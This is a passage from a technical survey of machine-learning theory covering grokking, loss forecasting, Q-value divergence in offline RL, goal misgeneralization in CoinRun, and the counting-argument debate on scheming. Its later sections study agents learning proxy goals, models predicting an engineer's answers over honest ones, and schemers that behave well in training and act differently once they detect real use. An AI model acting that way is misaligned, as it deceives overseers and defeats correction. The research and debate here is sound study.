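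Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, accept the switch to feature learning and describe grokking as a move between two regions of weight settings that fit the training data almost equally well. In singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of a region's minimum shrinks roughly as ε^μ, where μ is the region's local learning coefficient. Halving ε divides the volume by 4 if μ = 2, and by 1,024 if μ = 10. If the two regions have equal loss, Bayesian inference favors the one with the smaller μ. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 1 in μ makes that region about 1,000 times as probable.

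The paper's formulas don't establish this account's claim that the memorizing region has a larger μ than the generalizing one. For p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, they give a μ between about 2,800 and 27,000 for memorization, and about 81,000 for the late stage of training. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorization formula holds the hidden weights fixed. Cullen and colleagues note that the late figure would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer units, but the network would have to use fewer than about a third of them to bring the figure below 27,000.

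The measurements are better evidence. Over 100 training runs, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen questions improved. Estimating the coefficient requires only the training data, so it might give some warning of a sudden gain. However, the theory identifies which region Bayesian inference prefers but doesn't predict when gradient descent will reach it. The formulas also apply only to small networks whose units square their inputs.

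### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued that large language models also gain some skills abruptly, once they pass a threshold of size, data or compute. Critics replied that the abruptness could be a "mirage" created by the choice of metric, as Mallinar and colleagues recount. Accuracy doesn't measure how close a wrong answer is to the right one, so it can jump while the loss improves steadily.

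Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if every part is right. If the parts are independent, the accuracy on whole answers is the accuracy on each part raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each part | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on whole answers | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The first row could improve steadily while the second stayed near zero and then rose quickly. A forecaster could use the trend in the first row to predict the jump in the second. The jump would still matter to anyone who needs complete answers, even if it is an artifact of the metric.

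This can't be the whole explanation for sudden gains. In the experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, the test loss was as flat as the accuracy for the first several rounds, even when they measured it only on the output for the correct answer. The features improved steadily during this time, but both measures of that improvement required already having the solution, because one used its structure and the other compared the current features with the final ones. The experiments also used only small arithmetic tasks, so they show that real jumps are possible but don't establish that any particular jump in a language model was real.

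### Forecasting loss when methods change

The loss of large models has itself departed from its earlier trend. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, and is essentially the loss in pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a shared measure for safety standards in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

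Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year, so its slope is much less certain than the first.

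A fixed kernel can also produce a regular trend in loss. Suppose its eigenvalues fall steadily instead of in groups, with the i-th proportional to i^(−a), and the squared amount of each pattern in the target is proportional to i^(−b). After P examples, the model has learned roughly the first P patterns. The error left is the sum of i^(−b) over the rest, so

error ∝ P^(−(b − 1)),

provided that a and b are greater than 1 and b − 1 is less than 2a. For b = 1.1, ten times as many examples would leave 79% of the error. The scaling laws that developers use to forecast the loss of language models are power laws too, although they come from experiments with networks that learn features.

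If data or compute grows by the same factor every year, a power law predicts that the reducible part of the loss will shrink by the same percentage each year, so the absolute improvements should get smaller. For example, an error that falls by 20% a year goes from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, with drops of 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13. A sevenfold acceleration means that resources started growing much faster, methods changed, or both.

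The exponents a and b are specific to one kernel, one data distribution and one target. A new architecture changes the kernel, and new training data change the eigenfunctions as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much such changes mattered by training small models with each year's published methods and data sets. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient. They judged the models by benchmark scores because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different data.

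If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.1, that would reduce the error by about a third without any additional compute. Introducing the improvements gradually would make the trend look steeper than the law for any one method, while introducing them together would look like a break. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the latter happened at OpenAI, which had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and quickly increased the compute. gw offers this as the default explanation to beat, not as established fact. We can't distinguish it from a lasting acceleration using the loss figures alone. A power law for fixed methods is still a useful baseline because it shows how much improvement to expect from resources alone.

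Forecasting a model's loss also isn't enough to forecast its ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would not have predicted it.

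## Value estimates for actions the agent has never tried

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them, and it can usually try an action to see what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed record of what people or other agents did, which is useful where experiments would be slow or dangerous. The record covers a small part of what the agent could do, so a network has to estimate the value of the actions it leaves out. These estimates are outside the training distribution, and the agent can't check them by trying the actions.

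### Targets that move with the estimates

Each entry in the record lists a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r and the next state s′. The network's output Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward that will follow, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, such as 0.99, for every step of delay. Nobody knows the correct totals, so training moves Q(s, a) toward the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

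where the maximum is over every action a′ possible in s′. The target is the recorded reward plus the network's own estimate of what comes next. That estimate often belongs to an action missing from the record, and it changes whenever the weights do.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can create a feedback loop. Let x be a recorded pair (s, a), and let x* be the next state paired with its highest-valued action. When training raises the estimate at x, it also changes the estimate at x*, in proportion to the NTK between them. If the training target, which depends on the estimate at x*, rises by more than the estimate at x, the gap widens and the next training step raises both further.

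To make this exact, let X be all the recorded pairs, X* the corresponding next pairs and G a table of NTK values. The errors are u = Q(X) − r − γQ(X*). Suppose the learning rate η is small and the highest-valued actions stay the same. One step of gradient descent then changes Q(X) by −ηG(X, X)u and Q(X*) by −ηG(X*, X)u, so the new errors are

(I + ηA)u, where A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X).

The errors shrink to zero if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, and training diverges if any eigenvalue has a positive real part. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdamO* that the loop can't occur in ordinary regression, because the targets are fixed. This leaves only −G(X, X), which has no positive eigenvalues.

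With a single recorded pair, A is just a number. If γ = 0.99, k(x, x) = 1 and k(x*, x) = 1.2, then

A = 0.99 × 1.2 − 1 = 0.188.

Raising the estimate by 1 raises the target by 1.188, so training diverges. At a learning rate of 0.01, the error doubles about every 370 steps.

In this one-pair case, training diverges whenever k(x*, x) is more than about 1.01 times k(x, x). This can't happen with the squared-exponential kernel, because k(x*, x) is never larger than k(x, x). But in a ReLU network without biases, k(tx, x) = t k(x, x), so training diverges if x* is x scaled up by more than about 1%.

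### Forecasting the collapse

The errors would grow exponentially if the kernel were fixed, but in a real network the kernel changes as the errors grow, because larger outputs require larger weights. In an L-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L and the NTK by c^(2L−2). With two layers, both grow as c², so the kernel grows in proportion to the error. The error's growth rate is then proportional to the square of the error, so 1/‖u‖ falls linearly and reaches zero in finite time.

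Yue and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane and every reward is zero, so the correct value of every action is also zero. They trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden units on 100 recorded pairs. The theory predicts that 1/‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the size of the error, falls in a straight line, and they estimated the slope by fitting a line to the run between steps 450 and 500. The fitted line reached zero at step 605, and the network's outputs and weights overflowed at that step. According to the fitted line, the size of the error was only about 7 at step 500 and still only about 140 at step 600.

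Most value networks train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. The weights of a diverging network then grow at a constant rate, so the values of an L-layer network grow as time to the power L. Yue's group checked this on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for simulated robots, and the values from three-layer networks did grow as the cube of time. On the same data, the eigenvalue test separated runs whose values exceeded one million from runs whose values didn't. Within a run, the eigenvalue rose at about the same time as the values, so the test is more useful as evidence about the cause of divergence than as an early warning.

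Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, looked for an earlier warning of divergence in online training, where the agent collects new data as it learns. They trained 64 copies of an agent for a simulated two-legged walker, differing only in their random seeds, and 31 diverged within 80,000 steps. Ranking the runs by how much their value estimates grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000 gave the correct order of divergence for 78% of comparable pairs, and for 98% with a four-legged robot. At step 15,000, the estimates in the runs that later diverged were typically less than a hundredth of their final level.

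The growth slowed relative to an exponential in every diverging run examined, as Yue's theory for Adam predicts. The order of the failures was easier to forecast than their timing. Extending the early exponential trend predicted the walker's divergence a median of 32,000 steps too early.

### Layer normalization in value networks

Yue and colleagues attribute the large kernel values to how ReLU networks extrapolate. Outside the data, the output is nearly linear, so the highest estimate tends to lie at the edge of the range of allowed actions. When value estimates diverged in their experiments, the chosen actions were almost exactly at that edge, while the recorded actions were well inside it. The NTK between the data and such distant inputs is also large. In one very wide two-layer network, raising the estimate at (0.1, 0.2) raised the estimate at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much.

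Layer normalization keeps the NTK between a recorded input and a distant one below a constant, in line with the theorem by Ziomek and colleagues. With the normalized ReLU kernel given earlier, no input is more similar to x than x itself, so the eigenvalue for a single recorded pair can't exceed γ − 1, which is −0.01 for γ = 0.99.

With more than one recorded pair, this isn't enough to guarantee convergence. Take the squared-exponential kernel and two recorded inputs 1.67 apart, and suppose both targets use the same next input, halfway between them. That input has a similarity of 0.707 to each recorded input, and the recorded inputs have a similarity of 0.25 to each other. When both errors are equal, they grow at the rate

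0.99 × (0.707 + 0.707) − (1 + 0.25) = 0.15.

The shared next input is less similar to each recorded input than the recorded input is to itself, but both updates raise its value estimate. Yue and colleagues call their argument for layer normalization an intuitive explanation, not a rigorous proof.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence when layer normalization is combined with a penalty on large weights. In the example above, such a penalty would stop the growth if it shrank the weights at a rate above 0.15. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the theorem also requires the last hidden layer to be wide enough to represent the true values. Gallici and colleagues note that the learned values can be wrong even when training converges.

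In Yue's experiments, layer normalization kept both the eigenvalue and the value estimates low, while a weight penalty alone or dropout (randomly switching off units during training) made little difference. The table shows the effect on agents' scores, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The 1% data sets contain randomly chosen single steps, so they usually don't include what happened after the next state.

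| Method and data | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion Q-learning, six maze tasks, all data | 30 | 73 |
| CQL, nine movement tasks, 1% of data | 6 | 33 |
| TD3+BC, nine movement tasks, 1% of data | 8 | 25 |

All three methods already had some protection against unrecorded actions. CQL lowers the estimated values of those actions, while TD3+BC and diffusion Q-learning keep the agent's choices close to the recorded ones. With 1% of the data, the value estimates still diverged. Layer normalization then raised the scores to several times their previous level, but they remained far below the 90 or more that the best methods reach with all the data. On the movement tasks with full data, layer normalization made little difference.

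Yue's main reported average for the mazes is 81, but the version that achieved it also sampled successful attempts more often. Without normalization, diffusion Q-learning averaged 75 at its peak during training and 30 at the end, so it learned good behavior but didn't retain it. In one large maze, a weak constraint toward recorded actions led to a similar collapse, while a strong one prevented the agent from ever solving the maze because the recorded attempts were poor. With layer normalization, the weak constraint worked throughout training.

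Normalization can also reduce reward. Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of walkers, using normalization for one walker in each pair. None of the normalized networks diverged, while 17 of the others did. But in the 15 pairs where neither network diverged, the normalized one earned about a third as much reward as the other.

### What the eigenvalue test leaves out

Yue's analysis omits two common safeguards, the constraint toward recorded actions and the target network. A target network is an older or slowly updated copy of the weights that computes the targets, so that the targets don't change at every step. In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) prove that a target network can guarantee convergence if it is updated at the right frequency and some regularity conditions hold.

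Those conditions must exclude the one-pair example. If the targets stay frozen until the network fits them completely, each update of the copy multiplies the gap by 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.188, so after ten updates it is 5.6 times as large. Updating sooner, when the network has closed only a fraction p of the gap, multiplies it by 1 + 0.188p, which is still more than 1. Freezing the targets therefore slows the gap's growth but doesn't stop it. In Yue's experiments with reduced data, target networks helped, and adding layer normalization helped further.

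*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) extended the kernel equations for infinitely wide networks to frozen targets and changing batches of data. The resulting formula gave stable learning on a small grid world, a much easier setting than the robot tasks.

The test also assumes that training reaches a phase in which the chosen actions stop changing and the NTK changes only in overall scale. Yue and colleagues observed this in all their D4RL tasks but couldn't explain it. They don't expect it to hold in online training, where new data keep arriving. Before that phase, changes in the kernel may be useful. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) proves that, early in this kind of training, updating the hidden weights gives better predictions than training only the last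 layer. An eigenvalue calculated from the initial kernel could therefore be misleading.

Qiao and colleagues derived a version of the test that includes Adam's momentum. If the optimizer's steps are small enough, training still converges when every eigenvalue has a negative real part, but the kernel now weights each parameter by Adam's scaling. They used this to design an optimizer that keeps the rows or columns of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular. On movement tasks with 10,000 recorded steps, it raised TD3+BC's average score from 30 to 66. Five other methods, which had higher scores to begin with, each improved by 10% to 13% on average.

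### Choosing the most overestimated action

An agent can choose badly even without a feedback loop. Suppose 100 actions all have a true value of 0, and the network's estimates are correct on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 2.5, and the agent will choose that action. Without looking for errors, the agent finds the largest overestimate by maximizing its estimates, much as an adversary finds an image classifier's weak points by maximizing the classifier's loss. This differs from goal misgeneralization because the agent is pursuing the right reward with wrong estimates of how to get it.

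A network's errors also have a direction. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tested this by training value networks with the recorded next action in each target instead of the highest-valued one, so training involved no search for a maximum. It then looked for the action with the highest estimate in each state. The table gives the average size of these actions as a share of the largest size allowed.

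| Data set | Recorded actions | Highest-valued, no layer normalization | Highest-valued, with layer normalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-legged hopper | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Layer normalization limits how high the estimates can go, but the highest ones were still at the edge. To lower the estimates outside the data, the researchers multiply the rewards by a large constant, which in normalized networks reduces the NTK between recorded and distant actions. They also train the network to give very low values to impossible actions far outside the allowed range. The agent then prefers recorded actions, whether or not better ones exist.

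Stable values can also be very wrong. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounded version of the loop, in which a reward for an action also raises the same action's value in the next state. If the two values rise together, they settle at r/(1 − γ). For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100, but if the reward can be earned only once, the correct value is 1. This case would still pass the eigenvalue test, because A = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 is negative.

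In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Image-Based Grasping with Scarce Demonstrations*, Chan, Leung and Bergstra (2024) applied these ideas to a real robot arm that had to lift a bag of rice out of a bin. They removed the target network and added a penalty that pushes the last hidden layer's features for different state-action pairs toward being perpendicular. The penalty shrinks the last layer's contribution to the NTK between those pairs.

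After training on 50 human demonstrations, the agent succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 34% for imitating the demonstrations directly. Practice on the robot raised the agent's success rate to nearly 70% within 200 attempts. A version that also trained its image-processing layers passed 90% within 800 attempts.

A standard method with a target network never lifted the bag, even after 200 practice attempts on the robot, and neither did the same method with layer normalization. Without normalization, the method ended up moving the arm in one direction, toward a corner of the workspace away from the bin. Its value estimates seemed reasonable after offline training but diverged quickly once training on the robot began.

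## A game agent that learned the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Its best-known example uses a simple video game called CoinRun.

### The coin and the end of the level

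In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every level the coin was at the right end, next to a wall, so going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward.

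The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun*, testing their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them. A script that only chose at random between moving right, up-right and down-right collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it.

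The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the value of the current situation. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. They also tested levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall that the critic had learned to value.

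Similarly, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in mazes later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The training data didn't determine whether color or shape mattered, and the agent's bias favored color.

An agent that earns little reward may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may just be behaving badly. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent pursues the wrong goal if its reward is low and its behavior is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following a fixed rule for reacting to its surroundings. They checked the definition on artificial paths through a grid. Paths that led to the goal's old position had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence is the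 behavior itself.

### A kernel model of the ambiguity

A small kernel model shows how such an outcome can arise. Let c be 1 when the character is at the coin and 0 otherwise, and let w be 1 when it is at the wall. Suppose the wall feature is three times as strong as the coin feature, so that the kernel is

k = cc′ + (3w)(3w′) = cc′ + 9ww′.

In training, c and w are always equal. The value is 1 when both are 1, and 0 when both are 0. The rewarded situation has a similarity of 1 + 9 = 10 to itself, so kernel regression predicts

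f = (c + 9w)/10 = 0.1c + 0.9w.

Any two weights that add up to 1 would fit the training data equally well. Kernel regression picks the solution with the smallest norm, which divides the value between the features in proportion to the square of each one's strength. The coin would get half the value if the two features were equally strong, and about 1% if the wall feature were ten times as strong.

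The model should output 1 for a coin without a wall and 0 for a wall without a coin, but it outputs 0.1 and 0.9. Both errors can be predicted from the kernel and the training data, as in the voting example. The outputs blend the values that the two goals would give.

An agent that acts on these values has to choose between the coin and the wall, because touching the coin ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 per step. At that rate, the wall's value of 0.9 would fall below the coin's 0.1 only if the wall were about 2,200 steps farther away than the coin. A CoinRun episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the agent would consistently prefer the wall, even though its values give some weight to both.

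The factor of three is only an illustration and doesn't come from the real agent. The critic's lack of response to the coin suggests a share well below 0.1. The coin may still have had some influence on behavior, because the agent missed it somewhat less often than Langosco and colleagues estimated an agent would if the coin were invisible.

### Levels that separate the coin from the wall

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also went for coins elsewhere. But in mazes where the goal was somewhere in a region around the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until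 that region was quite large.

In the kernel model, a single varied level is enough if training runs to completion. In that level the coin is away from the wall and the value is still 1, so the coin's weight must be 1 and the wall's must be 0. But the network learns this slowly if such levels are rare. It first learns that the two weights sum to 1, which gives the 0.1 and 0.9 split. The correction to that split depends on a separate pattern with a much smaller eigenvalue, roughly 0.9p, where p is the share of rewarded examples in which the coin is away from the wall.

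| Share of coins away from the wall | Time to correct the split, relative to the time to learn the total |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 |
| 2% | 540 |
| 0.1% | 11,100 |

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how rare the varied levels can be before agents learn the wrong goal. They used three maze games, each with a "proxy" goal that usually coincides with the intended one. In one game, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so the proxy is to go to that corner. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in this game pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In another game, about 1% was enough. Much longer training helped only slightly in the one game for which they report it, so slow learning of the kind in the kernel model may be only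 part of the explanation.

They also prove that ordinary training does not rule out this failure. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and the goals call for different behavior in 1% of training levels. An agent that fails all of those levels and is perfect on the rest loses at most 0.01 in average reward. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can produce this agent. In new conditions where the goals call for different behavior in nearly every level, the same agent could lose almost all of the reward.

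The proposed alternative is to minimize the largest expected regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. During training, an adversary looks for levels with high regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of them. If an agent can observe the whole level and is within 0.01 of the optimum for this objective, its average regret is at most 0.01 under any mix of the available levels.

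Practical methods approximate this by keeping a store of levels with high estimated regret and training on them repeatedly. A more advanced version also makes small edits to those levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all of these methods led the agent to the cheese when 1% of levels separated the goals. When given the best possible reward for each level, the advanced version worked in all three games even if only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals.

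When the approach had to estimate the best possible reward from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. High rewards were so rare in that game's important levels that the estimates were misleading. The approach also needs a way to produce the unusual levels and a reward that is correct in them.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to train an agent without rewards from the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm compared the rewarded and unrewarded images from training with images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved. It produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for reaching the right. A person looked at an example of each and picked the coin. The agent trained on that reward collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels. An agent that maximized the average of the two candidates, with no help from a person, collected it in 65.4%. The person's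 choice gave the first agent one extra bit of information about the goal, but that agent also needed images in which the coin had been moved, so that the two goals differed.

### Could the neural tangent kernel predict the choice?

If no training level distinguishes the goals, the goal the agent learns depends on the network's prior. Larsen and Gillen begin *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* with the coin example and ask whether the NTK could predict which goal an agent will learn. In principle, one can list several possible sets of outputs for the new inputs, calculate the joint prior probability of each set and the training labels, and pick the most probable set.

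They conclude that little can be learned about alignment from this so far, because it is hard to express abstract properties in terms of kernel eigenfunctions. In their example, the eigenfunctions were mostly sine waves, and nobody knows how to write "is this network deceptive?" as a sum of sine waves. One reader suggested that more realistic problems would have different eigenfunctions, and the sine waves are partly a result of the example's inputs being evenly spaced on an interval. But different eigenfunctions would still be patterns over inputs, and someone would still have to work out which combinations of them amount to a goal. The coin-and-wall model avoids this problem only because its features are already "coin" and "wall".

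The post's NTK calculation also didn't fully match a trained network. One of the authors trained a three-layer ReLU network on five points and got a curve with two odd bumps. At one bump, the calculation correctly assigned more probability to a higher output, but the probability kept rising until the output was about 3, far above the network's curve. At the other, it assigned more probability to outputs in the wrong direction. The author suspected a mistake in the theory or the code, and the discussion didn't resolve it.

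A Gaussian is most probable at its mean, so a peak at 3 means that kernel regression with that kernel would also predict 3. Either the network was far from the kernel regime or the calculation was wrong. Another comment gives the negative log probability of the labels as roughly yᵀKy, but the correct expression is yᵀK⁻¹y, with the inverse of K. With one training label of 1 and a new input whose similarity to it is r, the correct formula makes r the most probable output, while the incorrect one makes it −r. If the code contained the same mistake, it could explain a prediction in the wrong direction.

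Even a correct kernel calculation would explain only part of the CoinRun result, because the agent's actions determined its training data, its value targets shifted during training, and feature learning probably changed its kernel.

### An impossibility result

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal behavior under every training distribution. Suppose also that, in some conditions outside training, pursuing the second goal would be very bad by the standard of the first. A training method that could produce any agent that performs optimally in training could then produce one that pursues the second goal in those conditions.

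This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. It is mainly useful for showing that a guarantee would need either training data that separate the goals or a training method that isn't indifferent between them. It doesn't establish how likely the agent is to learn the wrong goal.

Friedl and colleagues apply this idea to honesty. Suppose a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using feedback from a human engineer. If the engineer is always right in training but would miss subtle bugs elsewhere, a training method that favors neither outcome could produce a model that reports what it believes about the code or one that predicts what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will predict the engineer's answer, because honest answers get less reward.

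### The dispute over counting arguments

A larger dispute about scheming depends partly on whether training favors some goals over others that earn equally high reward. A scheming model behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power and pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses a "counting argument" for expecting training to produce such a model. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would serve all of them. On this argument, there are more possible schemers, so without other information one should expect training to find one.

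Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning predicts neural networks never generalize. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so almost every function that fits the 992 examples is wrong nearly everywhere else. The network still generalized to new questions.

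Belrose and Pope add that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. When another group rewarded networks for mistakes on held-out data, the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%. So training doesn't draw evenly from all the functions that fit the training data. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1%.

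Carlsmith replied that he prefers a looser version of the argument, which is only that many kinds of goal lead to scheming and we don't know enough about the biases of training to dismiss them. Networks generalize, so training must favor some property, but this is reassuring only if we can identify the property and show that schemers lack it. If the property is simplicity, schemers might have it, because their goals can be very simple. But Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires counts against it more than simple goals count in its favor.

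Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope's parody counts functions when it should count algorithms or settings of the weights. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalize. Belrose agreed that the distribution of initial weights is a suitable measure, but he didn't think an argument based on it was a counting argument, because it doesn't treat all outcomes as equally likely. That part of the disagreement is mostly about words. Which goals are probable under that measure and under actual training is still an empirical question.

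*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with a classic paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if its endpoints are picked at random, 1/2 if its midpoint is picked at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is picked at random in the disk. Similarly, the share of goals that are dangerous depends on how one describes the space of goals.

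A commenter answered that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any description that didn't deliberately favor them. The post's author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs easily, so a selection process can make a rare property common. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it provides less when the count is further from how developers train real systems. This seems right, and it makes the 0.1% figure look overconfident too, because the failure of one argument for scheming isn't strong evidence against scheming.

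Belrose and Pope cite spectral bias as evidence against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. This argument is weak as it stands. The kernel determines whether a change in the input counts as small, and training changes the kernel. If a network has learned features that distinguish tests from real use, the two situations are no longer similar under its kernel, even if they look almost the same to a person. Adversarial images also show that trained networks can respond sharply to tiny changes.

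The CoinRun results give each side some support. As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out, the agent trained with 2% of levels varied could have learned a strange rule that fitted only those levels, but it learned to go to the coin. When no levels varied, though, the agent's bias led it to the wrong goal. Varying the levels might also fail to correct a schemer, which would behave well on the varied levels whatever its goal was, although the CoinRun agents were far too simple to scheme.

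### A bias toward simple functions

The best evidence about the prior comes from a setting where one can list every function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that take seven binary inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, which allow about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which functions the networks computed. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far its list of 128 answers could be compressed.

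The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. In networks with a strong simplicity bias, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects cancel, so simple and complex functions were about equally probable as groups. If the bias were slightly weaker and the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), complex functions would dominate, because functions with 100 more bits of complexity would together be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable.

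Mingard and colleagues confirmed this by using larger initial weights to weaken the bias toward simple functions in networks with tanh activations. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But after training on 64 of the 128 inputs, these networks did much worse on simple targets than networks with the stronger bias. A learner that picked uniformly at random from the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

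They also predicted which functions gradient descent would find. To do this, they combined the prior from random weights with how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The predictions captured the main pattern, which supports Belrose and Pope's claim that training doesn't draw evenly from the functions that fit, and Hubinger's claim that the weights are the right thing to count. Image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed similar patterns, but they were too large for the full calculation.

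The implications for goals are much less clear. K describes a classifier's list of answers, and an agent's goal isn't such a list. Two agents with different goals can behave identically in training, and a simply stated goal can require complicated behavior. Mingard and colleagues studied only supervised classification, and suggest that much recent progress in large models comes from biases other than the initial preference for simplicity.

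If the bias toward simplicity extends to goals, it helps only when the intended goal is the simplest one that fits the training data. In the seven-input experiments, the strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the target. The CoinRun result looks similar, since moving right doesn't require recognizing a coin.

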